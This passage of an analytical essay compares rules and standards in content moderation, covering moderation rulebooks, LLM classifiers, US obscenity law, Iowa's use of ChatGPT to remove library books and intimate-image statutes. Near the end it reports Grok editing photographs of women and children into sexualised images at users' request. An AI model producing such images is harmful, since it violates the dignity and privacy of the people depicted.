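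Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed policy on romantic talk costs $45,000 more to write than a one-sentence standard. A reviewer who has the detailed policy decides faster, which saves $1.90 per case. The policy breaks even at

$$N = \frac{45{,}000}{1.90} \approx 23{,}700$$

cases. The imaginary filter in the first section flagged 2,880 of every 100,000 replies. If a person checked every flagged reply, the policy would pay for itself after the chatbot had sent about 820,000 replies to minors. A large service might send that many in a day, and a small one might never do so.

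Kaplow also counted the effort people spend finding out what the law requires before they act. These people usually far outnumber those who end up in front of an official, and a standard tends to take them more effort than a rule because they have to predict how someone will interpret it. If 20,000 parents and app developers each saved 60 cents' worth of time by consulting the detailed policy, the total saving would be $12,000 and the break-even point would fall to about 17,400 cases. Kaplow added that people are more likely to comply with a law they can easily understand, though a detailed policy brings neither benefit if it is so long that nobody reads it.

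If the detailed policy's poor fit did 40 cents more harm per case than the errors people make under the standard, the net saving would drop to $1.50 per case. Leaving aside the parents and developers, the company would need 30,000 cases to break even. If the extra harm exceeded $1.90 per case, no number of cases would justify the policy, and a busier service would lose more. High volume is therefore a good argument for detailed rules only when the rules are reasonably accurate.

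Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, applied Kaplow's reasoning to online platforms. They argued that because people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, it is worth putting a great deal of effort into writing detailed rules in advance. But in some areas the relevant context varies too much for anyone to write it all down, and there, they said, it may be better to judge speech after it appears. They also thought that breaking a norm can be useful, because deciding whether to punish the offender makes a community ask whether it still believes in the norm. If a filter blocks the message beforehand, the community loses that chance. Chiao and Harel favoured prevention mainly for narrowly defined, high-stakes speech under stable and widely shared norms. Affectionate talk from a chatbot hardly fits this description, since people have had only a few years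 to form views about it.

### Facebook and YouTube write rulebooks

The large platforms began with something close to pure standards. In Facebook's early years, moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, with no reasons given. Charlotte Willner, who worked there, recalled that most of the training amounted to taking down whatever made you feel bad. At YouTube in 2006, a team of ten had one page of bullet points on subjects such as animal abuse and visible blood. By that autumn the page had become a six-page booklet, and exceptions soon followed. In 2007, staff removed an untitled video of someone beating an Egyptian protester, then realised it was evidence of a human rights abuse, restored it and added an exception to the ban on violence.

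Dave Willner, who later co-wrote the 2024 advice on policies for language models, drafted most of a new internal rulebook of roughly 15,000 words at Facebook in 2009. He thought that forty college students told to delete "all racist speech" would never agree on what was racist, and he compared drafting the rules to technical writing. He said that you cannot tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, so you tell them to delete photos with orange hats in them.

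A ban on orange hats is easy to enforce, but it is a poor substitute for a ban on ugly clothes because some orange hats look good and many other clothes are ugly. Facebook's test for credible threats had the same weakness. Moderators removed a post if it specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. However frightening it was, a post that named a victim and a weapon but no time or place would have met only two of the four conditions.

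Kaplow's calculation explains part of this history, because the number of posts grew enormously. By 2021 Facebook was acting on more than 585 million pieces of content a year, and almost any amount of drafting work is small compared with that volume of decisions. But the workforce had changed too. The early moderators were mostly young Americans in California who resembled the early users, so they may all have read a loose instruction in much the same way. Facebook then began hiring moderators through contractors in Dublin and opened a team in Hyderabad, while its users spread around the world. It could no longer rely on shared instincts, and a rulebook was a way to get similar decisions without them.

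### When a machine can apply the standard

The saving of $1.90 per case depended on human reviewers being slow. Suppose judging a reply with a language model costs 0.2 cents under the one-sentence standard and 0.1 cents under the detailed policy. The saving falls to 0.1 cents per case, and the break-even point rises from 23,700 cases to 45 million. In practice, the detailed policy may cost more to apply than the standard, because companies that sell access to language models generally charge by the amount of text processed. The case for writing it would then depend on other benefits, such as fewer mistakes, more consistent decisions, and users who know what to expect.

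Scholars disagree about whether cheap computing favours rules or standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that it favours standards, because computers make it easier to predict how a court will apply them, and unpredictability was their main disadvantage. Chiao and Harel expected it to favour rules made in advance, because machines could also devise ever finer filters. Both effects are plausible, since a model can reduce the work of drafting rules and of deciding cases. Which matters more will depend on whether a company finds it harder to write good rules or to check a model's judgement.

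In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Casey and Niblett predicted that lawmakers would eventually not have to choose between the two. A legislature would state a general goal, and machines would translate it into micro-directives, "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". To keep road deaths below a certain number, for instance, a system might give each driver a personal speed limit that changed with the weather, the time of day and the driver's record. The limit would be as simple to follow as a rule but would suit the circumstances, as a standard is meant to. Their *Self-Driving Contracts* extended the idea to private agreements, whose general aims a machine would convert into specific instructions at the time of performance.

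A filter that checks each chatbot reply before sending it is already quite close to this. The company supplies a general aim, and the system turns it into a command to send or withhold a particular reply. The weak point is the aim, which may not be measurable. If a legislature wants fewer road deaths, the machine can count them, but a ban on "romantic" talk gives it nothing to count. The ban's possible purposes lead to different commands about the hospital reply, and better prediction won't reveal which purpose to pursue.

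Endicott and Yeung (2021) object to unrestrained personalisation by computer on rule-of-law grounds. They argue that it is incompatible with the state's duties to respect people's capacity to run their own lives and to exercise its own capacity to govern. Someone who receives a separate instruction for every situation has no general law to think about, plan around or challenge. The objection seems right for a citizen facing the police. It has less force when a filter only controls a company's own chatbot, because the chatbot has no life to plan, although the girl waiting for a reply does have an interest in knowing what the service will refuse to send her.

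*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* warns that computer code is designed to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility on which legal language depends. This is a strong objection to turning a statute into ordinary software, but it applies less well to language models, which take instructions in ordinary words and can respond to context nobody listed. However, it is hard to tell what a language model responded to.

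People harmed by such a decision may also be unable to inspect the system that made it. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives the example of breathalysers, whose makers have often refused to show defendants the source code. Courts have often sided with the makers, and the few defendants who got access usually had to fight for years.

### "Rules by the millions"

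Keydar and colleagues think platforms combine rules and standards in a strange way, writing rules but using systems that enforce them as if they were standards. Their example is Facebook's policy on hate speech, which the company now calls hateful conduct.

The 2011 public version was about 50 words long and mainly asked users not to single people out by race, religion and similar characteristics. It grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, and the company cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. Keydar and colleagues treat length as one sign of a more rule-like text. They also point out that the company broke broad terms into smaller defined ones, added specific examples of banned comparisons, wrote exceptions, and sorted violations into tiers. Executives said repeatedly that they wanted users to know where the lines were, which supports the same reading.

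The trend is real, but the word counts exaggerate it. Facebook had Willner's long internal rulebook two years before it published those 50 words, so moderators were already applying detailed rules while the public text was vague. In April 2018 the company moved its internal guidelines into the public document. Some of the growth therefore comes from disclosing existing rules, which matters a great deal for fair notice, rather than from replacing standards with rules. The current text also keeps plenty of standards. For example, it defines slurs partly as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", which a labeller can't check as directly as whether someone is wearing an orange hat.

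Early filters searched for banned words. They were predictable, but they removed reclaimed slurs and missed deliberate misspellings. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled, so their decisions could still be loosely traced to human judgements. A large language model can use many features of a message at once, and can connect a coded phrase with the group it refers to even if the policy never mentions the phrase. Keydar and colleagues compare this to a judge applying a standard, because much of the decision is made when the case comes up.

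They then qualify the comparison, because the model does no moral weighing and calculates its answer mechanically. They describe what it learned in training as millions of tiny rules, each sensitive to some detail of language or context, which combine with different weights to produce a decision. They call this "rules by the millions" and propose it as a third category beside rules and standards.

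To illustrate it, they gave Google's Gemini a one-line definition of hate speech and asked it to classify three versions of a sentence repeating the antisemitic claim that Jews own nearly all of America's major television channels. Gemini labelled the sentence hate speech when it stood alone and when it attributed the claim to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but not when it began by attributing the claim to the New York Times.

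The definition covered attacks on a group and incitement of hatred against it, but did not mention who was speaking. Someone applying it strictly would have had little reason to treat the newspaper and the strategist differently, so the test shows that the model relied on something outside the written definition. Three sentences are far too few to show that the model reliably changes its answer when relevant context changes and keeps it the same when only irrelevant details change. The different treatment of the two sources could as easily be a bias as a sensible use of context.

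The choice of definition matters even more. The model was given one line about attacks and hatred, which is itself a standard, so it naturally exercised judgement. Measuring the supposed gap between detailed rules and loose enforcement would require giving the model the detailed rules. Researchers could compare its decisions under the 50-word policy and the 1,300-word one, then change details that the longer policy makes irrelevant and see whether the decisions change. Experiments on detailed written definitions come closer to this. Facebook's own system may also behave differently from a general chatbot with a short prompt. Its parent company, Meta, announced in May 2025 that it was testing language models trained on its policies, and reported that they did better than human reviewers in some areas. Keydar and colleagues accept that such training could make a model follow rules more consistently,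 but warn that too much of it would destroy the sensitivity to context that made the model worth using.

Their thesis therefore rests mostly on how language models are built, which supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. A deployed model's learned weights normally stay the same between updates, so in Kaplow's terms, much of the content is fixed before any user acts, as with a rule. But nobody wrote that content down as a set of decisions, and neither the user nor the policy writer can look it up. It therefore provides little of the notice or restraint on discretion that makes people willing to accept rigid rules.

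## What obscenity law shows about defining sexual content

The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, so American judges needed a way to tell which books and films a state could ban. The Supreme Court began trying to define obscenity in 1957, but a majority of justices did not agree on a lasting test until 1973. That test combines rules and standards, and legislators still adapt it to keep sexual material away from children.

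### Sixteen years without an agreed test

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, under a law against mailing "obscene, lewd, lascivious or filthy" material. Justice William Brennan defined material as obscene if it deals with sex in a way that appeals to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. Juries had to decide whether the dominant theme of the whole work would appeal to that interest in the average person, applying the community standards of the day. This improved on an English test from 1868, which let courts condemn a book for a few passages that might corrupt the most impressionable reader. But the terms "prurient" and "community standards" also needed interpretation.

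In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), six Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the conviction of a Cleveland Heights cinema manager fined for showing *The Lovers*, a French film with an explicit love scene. No more than two of the six signed any one opinion. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the Constitution let states ban only hard-core pornography. He declined to define it, writing "I know it when I see it", and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

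Stewart gave a label without a definition. A labeller like him may be perfectly consistent, and engineers could probably train a classifier to imitate his decisions. But a cinema manager choosing films could find out how Stewart would judge one only by showing it, losing at trial and appealing to the Supreme Court.

Two years later, three U.S. Supreme Court justices proposed a test that required prosecutors to prove a work was "utterly without redeeming social value". In *Miller v. California* (1973), Chief Justice Warren Burger called this burden "virtually impossible" to meet because it meant proving a negative.

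By then the Court was deciding obscenity cases without an agreed test. In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), a newsstand clerk had sold two paperbacks, *Lust Pool* and *Shame Agent*, to a plain-clothes policeman. The justices set out their competing tests in a short unsigned opinion. Two denied that states could suppress such books at all, another would have allowed bans only on hard-core pornography, and others used versions of the social-value test. The conviction failed under all of these views, so the Court reversed it. By 1973 it had decided 31 cases this way, reversing whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, found the material protected.

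Burger complained that the practice had turned the Court into "an unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States". Companies follow a similar practice when they show an item to several labellers and record the majority answer. The vote decides that item's label, but it is a poor guide to the next item if the labellers had different reasons.

Marvin Miller advertised illustrated sex books by mass mailing. Five of his brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. They complained to the police, and a jury convicted Miller. In a five-to-four decision, the Supreme Court announced a new test for obscenity and sent the case back to California.

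Brennan dissented because, after sixteen years of trying, he had concluded that no formula could separate obscenity from protected speech clearly enough. He would still have let states protect children and unwilling adults. Burger replied that Brennan had not explained how anyone could define obscenity more precisely for those groups than for willing adults. This is a good objection, and it also applies to content policies. Banning material only when it is shown to children may make the ban easier to justify, but the policy still has to define the material.

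### The three parts of *Miller*

Under *Miller*, a state may treat a work as obscene only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes.

| | Prurient interest | Patent offensiveness | Lack of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the work appeal to a prurient interest in sex? | Does it show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines? | Does it lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value? |
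| **Measure** | The average person, applying community standards | Community standards, within the limits of the state's definition | A reasonable person, wherever the trial takes place |
| **Who answers** | The jury | The jury, but appeal courts enforce an outer limit | The jury at first, with independent review on appeal |
| **Role of the whole work** | The appeal must come from the work as a whole | The question concerns particular depictions | A serious work can include explicit scenes |

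The first two parts depend on local opinion. Burger thought the country was too big and diverse for a single standard of offensiveness, and he saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerated. The Court approved the use of California's standards by Miller's jury. The jurors had some evidence of those standards from a statewide survey by the state's expert, a police officer. Burger accepted that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same material.

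The second part also contains something closer to a rule, since the state must define the sexual conduct in advance. Burger thought this would give dealers fair notice. His examples of what a state might list included patently offensive depictions of "ultimate sexual acts", real or simulated, and "lewd exhibition of the genitals", though "lewd" still requires a value judgement.

In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court limited how far local opinion could go. A jury in Albany, Georgia, had convicted Billy Jenkins, a cinema manager, for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film for which Ann-Margret received an Oscar nomination. Every justice voted to reverse the conviction. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that juries do not have "unbridled discretion" to decide what is patently offensive. The film contained some nudity and made clear when characters were having sex,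 but the camera did not show their bodies at those moments. It therefore did not depict the kind of conduct *Miller* had described, however strongly people in Albany disapproved.

The list of acts therefore informs the public and also limits the jury. A content policy can use a list the same way. If a policy on sexual content covers only depictions of specified acts, a labeller who finds a kiss distasteful has no authority to remove it.

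The third part protects serious work even when most local people dislike it. Burger gave the example of medical textbooks, which need graphic illustrations. But the Court had remarked a year earlier that printing a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an otherwise obscene book does not protect it. So someone has to judge what the explicit and serious material each contribute to the whole.

*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) settled whose judgement of a work's value counts in an obscenity trial. Two shop attendants in Rockford had sold pornographic magazines to police, and the trial judges told the juries to ask how ordinary adults in Illinois would judge the magazines' value. Justice Byron White held that this was wrong because a work's value does not depend on how widely local people accept it. Jurors should instead ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. Justice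 Scalia agreed that precedent required this test but doubted that reasonableness could settle questions of art, and wrote of taste that "there is no use litigating about it".

The change still matters, although Scalia's doubt is fair. White's version lets the seller of a novel argue that most people in Illinois are wrong to see no value in it, while under a community standard, evidence of that majority view would strongly support a conviction.

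### Why "patently offensive" failed on its own

In the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress borrowed only part of *Miller*. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to display "patently offensive" descriptions of "sexual or excretory activities or organs" online where someone under 18 could see them. A separate provision covered "indecent" messages. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law, the government argued that "patently offensive" could not be too vague because the Court had used the phrase in *Miller*.

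Justice John Paul Stevens rejected that argument in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). In *Miller* the phrase applied only to sexual conduct that state law specifically defined, but the Act contained no such definition and extended to organs and excretion. The Act also did not require material to appeal to prurient interest or to lack serious value. Stevens explained that a definition with three limits can be clear even if one of them is vague alone. He wrote that the word "trunk" might mean luggage, swimwear, part of a tree or an animal's nose, but its meaning is clear in a three-part description of a species of large grey animals.

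Stevens thought the missing value requirement was especially important because it lets appeals courts set a national minimum of protection that local juries cannot lower. Without it, a discussion of birth control or prison rape might be a crime. A parent who emailed birth-control information to a seventeen-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive, even if nobody at home did. Since anyone could read most of what appeared online, a local standard would in practice let the most easily offended community decide for the whole country.

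The Court held that the Act suppressed too much protected speech, partly because its wording was unclear. It did not decide whether the Act was void for vagueness. The case still shows the risk of copying a familiar phrase from a legal test into a content policy. A company that bans "patently offensive" messages has copied the part of the test that depends most on the other parts.

### Material harmful to minors

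A magazine can be legal to sell to an adult but illegal to sell to a child. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), a Long Island shopkeeper named Sam Ginsberg had sold two magazines with pictures of naked women to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York had a separate offence of selling material "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The statute adapted each part of the obscenity test of the time to minors, including whether adults in the community would consider the material suitable for them. It also defined the nudity and sexual conduct it covered.

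On the same day, in *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court struck down a city ordinance that let a board classify films as unsuitable for young people. One criterion was whether a film portrayed "sexual promiscuity" in a way likely to encourage it, but the ordinance did not define the term. Both laws had the legitimate aim of protecting children, but only New York's described the material closely enough.

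"Minors" is a broad category, since a book that is wrong for a six-year-old may suit a seventeen-year-old. Virginia's highest court addressed this in 1988 by holding that a book is not harmful to minors if it has serious value for a legitimate minority of normal, older adolescents. A content policy needs boundary rulings like this one. The ruling settles many disputes in one sentence, though it also means that younger children can reach books their parents might object to.

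#### One third of a website

A 2023 Texas law added a numerical threshold to this standard. It requires a commercial website to check that its users are adults if more than one third of its material is "sexual material harmful to minors", which the law defines with a version of *Miller* adapted to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. The Court found that the law burdened adults' access to protected speech only incidentally, so it applied a less demanding test than it uses for most laws that single out speech by its content. Thomas also thought that Texas could reasonably treat a site with a higher proportion of sexual material as less suitable for children.

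The fraction is less exact than it looks because someone has to classify the material before calculating it. Suppose a site has 10,000 items, of which 3,000 are clearly harmful to minors and another 700 are arguable. The share is 30% if reviewers decide every arguable case in the site's favour and 37% if they decide them all against it. The law also does not specify what to count. If a site has 100 long videos that are harmful to minors and 900 photographs that are not, the harmful material is 10% of the files but might account for most of the viewing time.

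An automated count can tip a site over the line by itself. In the notation of the first section, if $b$ is the true share, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ the share of other items it wrongly flags, the measured share is

$$q = rb + f(1-b)$$

Take the same site and suppose the true share is 30%. A filter with 90% recall that wrongly flags 10% of everything else will report

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$$

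which is just over a third. The site can correct the figure by having people check a sample, estimating $r$ and $f$, and solving for $b$. That works for mistakes about clear cases, but for the 700 arguable items there is no agreed answer to correct towards.

The age-check rule in Texas's House Bill 18 uses the same one-third threshold, and as the Fifth Circuit described it, a service must monitor its own content to find out whether it has passed it. A site over the threshold can then keep minors out without having to assess individual items. This may be why some advocates of regulation prefer age checks to content rules. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions on AI products, most of which do not mainly distribute obscenity, and to require user accounts and age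 verification. That advice avoids having to define romantic or sexual talk, but only by restricting children's access to harmless conversation as well.

### Could a filter apply *Miller*?

Prurient interest depends on the whole work, but a filter often receives only part of it. The same photograph of a naked body can illustrate an article about breast cancer or advertise a pornographic site, and a classifier given only the photograph will give both copies the same score. Engineers can supply the surrounding page, but they first have to decide what counts as the work. This is obvious for a novel but not for a chatbot conversation that has lasted eight months, where the work might be the latest reply, that evening's exchange or the entire history. A single sexual scene would carry very different weight in each.

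Local standards are harder to reproduce. Jurors draw on knowledge of where they live, while a platform's labellers may live in another country. Past verdicts would not help engineers much, because each covers a whole work and comes without reasons. Disagreement between towns would also produce a blended score, as it did when labellers read "romantic" in two ways. If 70% of people in one town and 20% in another find an image patently offensive, a model trained equally on both, without knowing which town each label came from, would score it at about 0.45. A platform that removes images scoring above 0.5 would allow it in both towns, even though a jury in the first might well have convicted.

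The list of acts is the easiest part to automate. A model can often detect intercourse from the scene alone, because its presence is usually a question of fact. But patent offensiveness depends on how the author or director handled the scene, and a filter that ignores this will ban much more than *Miller* allows.

Serious value may be the hardest element to judge. At a trial, the defence can call critics or scholars to explain why a work matters, although the Court has not required prosecutors to call experts of their own. A filter classifies a work without such testimony. A language model's training data may include reviews that praise Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but it will include nothing about a poem that a seventeen-year-old posted this morning. The model would probably recognise established value more easily than new value, which is uncomfortably close to the reliance on popular acceptance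 that White rejected in *Pope*.

Much of this criticism applies to a badly designed filter. A company can give a language model the entire book or conversation, the list of acts, the reader's age and a description of the standards to apply. It can ask about each part separately and require the model to quote the passage it relied on, so a person can check the answer. It could also commission a survey like the one in Miller's trial and put the results in the policy. This is a strong reply to the complaint about missing context, and for listed acts such a system might be more consistent than a jury. But someone still has to choose whose standards to survey, and *Jenkins* and *Pope* suggest that someone with authority to overrule the system should read the disputed works.

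### Nineteen books in Iowa

In 2023 an Iowa school district tried a much cruder version. A new state law, Senate File 496, required school libraries to hold only "age-appropriate" books and excluded material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* reports that Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in Mason City, thought "age-appropriate" was fairly subjective but the rule about sex acts was more objective. She also said it was "simply not feasible" to read every book.

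*An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that officials took a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex. They then asked ChatGPT whether each of the almost fifty remaining titles contained a description of a sex act. ChatGPT answered yes for nineteen, and the district removed them. They included *Beloved*, *The Color Purple*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, a non-fiction book about a high-school football team in Texas.

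The Iowa school district checked ChatGPT's answers. A librarian reviewed the final list, and the superintendent compared it with BookLooks, a website where parents review books. *Friday Night Lights* stayed on the list. Its author, Buzz Bissinger, said it depicted no sexual acts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* (2023) reported that when the district asked whether the book depicted a sexual act, ChatGPT answered yes, but when a reporter asked much the same question, it answered no. The district then reversed the ban on the book.

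When Popular Science ran the nineteen titles through ChatGPT again, ChatGPT labeled only four as explicit. That gap proves less than it seems to, because the magazine asked about "explicit or sexual scenes", and a book can describe a sex act without being explicit. The results for *The Kite Runner* are more worrying, because ChatGPT first reported little or no explicit sexual content, then confirmed that the novel describes a sexual assault.

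These failures are weak evidence against the careful system described above. The district gave the chatbot a title and a question, but not the book's text or the legal definition, so the district was effectively asking about the book's reputation. A current model that could read the whole book and had to quote the offending passage would probably have cleared *Friday Night Lights*. The episode better shows how officials act under pressure. Pendharkar reported that the state had given officials no guidance on applying the law, and that the superintendent removed the books partly so that teachers would not fear discipline.

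Iowa did have a definition in its criminal code, which lists six kinds of sexual contact: penetration, contact involving the mouth or genitals, touching another person's genitals or anus, ejaculation onto someone, the use of sex toys, and touching oneself at another person's direction. The list does not include kissing or nudity. But the law does not define "description". George Orwell's *1984* makes clear that Winston and Julia have sex but describes very little of it, and the six categories do not settle whether that counts as a description.

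The law also has no equivalent of *Miller*'s first and third parts, which consider the work as a whole, so one brief passage is enough to exclude a novel. Iowa did keep a list of acts, whereas Congress had kept only the vague standard in 1996. Iowa's version is easier for a machine to apply, but it removes far more serious literature.

Publishers, teachers, a student's mother and several authors sued. The authors included John Green and Jodi Picoult, who each had a book on Mason City's list. In December 2023 a federal district court blocked the library restrictions. According to *Penguin Random House LLC v. Robbins*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, the court called the law "incredibly broad" and found that schools had removed hundreds of books. In 2024 the appeals court told the judge to reconsider, and he blocked the restrictions again, relying partly on *Ginsberg*.

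The Eighth Circuit's *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2026) lifted that block in April. Judge Ralph Erickson treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so the state needed to show only that its restrictions were reasonably related to legitimate educational concerns. It did not have to show that the books were obscene, even for minors. The plaintiffs had argued that the law forced librarians to make judgement calls. Erickson answered that the six categories meant librarians did not have to rely on their own idea of a sex act, and that the restrictions were "neither amorphous nor unreasonable". He sent the case back to the district court to decide the merits. In May the Eighth Circuit (2026) refused to rehear a companion case about other parts of the law.

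Erickson was right that the list settles what a sex act is, but librarians evidently still disagree about what it means to describe one. Jensen (2026), in *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books*, a newsletter that campaigns against book bans, reported in September that at least nine districts had removed *1984* since the ruling and that one Des Moines suburb had removed more than 210 titles. Annie's Foundation, a local group that tracks the removals, found that books one district considered illegal remained on the shelves in another. Some of that variation may come from haste or caution about penalties, but a state ruling on how much a passage must describe would remove at least one cause.

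## Defining "intimate" images

Laws on intimate images also begin with lists of body parts and acts, but they protect the person in the picture. A couple may willingly exchange a photograph, and one of them then commits a crime by posting it after a break-up. The image is the same in both cases, so even perfect nudity detection would not be enough to establish wrongdoing without other evidence.

### Three definitions

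In May 2025 the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish certain real or fake intimate pictures of people. The Act's text, in AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*, takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 law in the U.S. Code that lets victims sue. The UK's Sexual Offences Act 2003 refers to an "intimate state". Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share, without the person's consent, a picture that shows or appears to show them in that state. EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to create a similar offence by June 2027 but lets them decide much of the detail.

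| | US: Take It Down Act and 15 U.S.C. 6851 | England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act 2003 as amended | EU: Directive 2024/1385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body parts** | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple | All or part of the exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts | "Intimate parts", with no list |
| **Acts** | Sexually explicit conduct; display or transfer of sexual fluids | Anything a reasonable person would consider sexual; using the toilet and related personal care | "Sexually explicit activities" |
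| **Clothing** | "Uncovered", with no further explanation | "Exposed" includes parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, or under underwear alone | No provision |
| **Identifiability** | A face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears in connection with the picture | "Another person", with no separate test | "A person", with no separate test |
| **Consent** | The crime requires lack of consent for fakes, and a reasonable expectation of privacy for authentic pictures | No consent, and no reasonable belief in consent | No consent |
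| **Synthetic images** | Fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture | Images that appear to be a photograph or film | Material that makes a person appear to engage in sexually explicit activities |
| **Exceptions and limits** | Matters of public concern; voluntary public exposure; good-faith medical, legal and police uses; for adults, the publisher must intend or cause harm | Things ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding; some voluntary public exposure; earlier public sharing with consent; a defence of reasonable excuse | Publication must be likely to cause serious harm; safeguards for free expression, the arts and the sciences |

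The English definition settles the most questions in advance. A policy writer could copy its treatment of underwear and wet clothing almost word for word. But its test for acts is partly a standard, because someone has to decide what a reasonable person would consider sexual.

The American list is shorter and has a drafting error. Sexually explicit conduct appears as a sub-item under "the display or transfer of bodily sexual fluids", although Congress presumably meant it to stand alone. The official code marks a stray "and" after it with the note "So in original". A filter that followed this structure literally would flag sex only when fluids were visible.

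The directive covers manipulated material only if the person appears to take part in sexually explicit activities. A fake nude of a woman who is just standing may fall outside it, because she isn't doing anything sexual and the intimate parts in the picture aren't hers. Member states can close this gap in their own laws.

### What the picture cannot show

A classifier can often detect an uncovered breast or a sexual act, and it may detect transparent fabric too. But a picture doesn't show whether the person consented or had an expectation of privacy. A photograph from a nudist beach and one from a hidden camera may look much the same. A filter can also find a face without identifying the person, and the American definition allows identification by a birthmark that perhaps only the person's family would recognise.

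It may even be impossible to tell from a picture whether it is authentic. The American offence covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture, and its elements differ for fakes and authentic pictures. The more convincing a fake is, the harder it is to tell from the picture which elements apply.

Under the distinction Scalia drew in *Williams*, consent is a clearly defined fact that can be hard to establish. Asking more labellers to look at the picture would be useless, but asking the woman in it might settle the matter. "Public concern" is different because it requires a judgement about what the public has a legitimate interest in seeing. A reviewer could know every fact about a leaked photograph of a senator and still be unsure whether it is a matter of public concern.

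A complaint is usually the best evidence of identity and consent. Under the Take It Down Act, the person in the picture, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, help the platform find the picture, state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and give contact details. But this is only one side's account, and the sender might be impersonating the person in the picture, or might have agreed to publication and now regret it. The uploader may have messages or a signed release showing consent. The caption and surrounding posts can help show whether the picture appears in a news report or on a harassment forum.

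A platform can find copies of a picture that somebody has already reported by comparing hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. An exact hash normally changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so the platform can treat two hashes that differ in only a few digits as a match. This catches more copies, but the platform has to set another threshold for how many digits may differ.

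A match links the new upload to an earlier report or decision, so it provides no new evidence about consent. If the first decision was wrong, the software will repeat it. It can also miss a change in circumstances, such as when a woman decides to publish a photograph she once had removed.

### Five pictures under the three definitions

Suppose someone edits a bikini onto a photograph of a fully dressed woman and posts the result. The American definition doesn't cover the picture, because none of the listed body parts is uncovered. The English definition includes breasts and buttocks covered only by underwear. It probably excludes this picture too, because a bikini is swimwear and people ordinarily see bikinis in public, but lace underwear of the same size or a sexual pose could change that. The EU provision on manipulated material applies only if she appears to take part in sexually explicit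 activities.

Under English law, a breast visible through transparent clothing, such as a wet T-shirt, counts as exposed. An American court would have to decide whether a nipple visible in this way is "uncovered", and courts in EU countries will have to look to the wording of their national laws. A company operating in all these places needs a boundary ruling on transparent clothing before its labellers start work.

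A breastfeeding photograph meets the American definition only if the nipple is visible and the mother did not voluntarily show it in public. English law excludes some images as too ordinary to protect, but specifically exempts breastfeeding from that exclusion. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells officers that these pictures may show an intimate state if they meet the test for exposed body parts. A stranger who photographed a mother in a café could still argue that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy there. Under the directive, the answer depends on whether national law treats the breast as an intimate part and whether publication is likely to cause serious harm.

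A surgeon's photograph of a reconstructed breast can meet the American definition, but the law exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for medical education. English law has no medical exception as broad, so a surgeon who published the photograph without consent might have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. The directive has no medical exception either, though it preserves the freedom of the sciences and covers only disclosures likely to cause serious harm. An ex-husband who posted the same photograph to mock the patient could hardly rely on any of these protections.

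None of the three definitions clearly covers a photograph of a Muslim woman at home without the headscarf she always wears in public, even if publishing it would hurt her. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 does cover it, because the Act treats a picture as intimate if it shows someone without religious or cultural attire that they consistently wear in public, in circumstances where they would reasonably expect privacy. A filter cannot identify such pictures from the image alone, because the image doesn't show that the woman usually wears a headscarf. The platform will probably learn that only from her or from someone who knows her.

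### Grok and the bathing suits

The bikini example became a public controversy in January 2026. Users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear.

The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony about a study of an AI editing tool, evidently Grok, in its first eleven days on a social media site. The study estimated that about 65% of the tool's images were photorealistic and sexualised, or roughly three million, including 23,000 of children. But "sexualised" was the study's own category, so these figures don't show how many images met a legal definition of "intimate".

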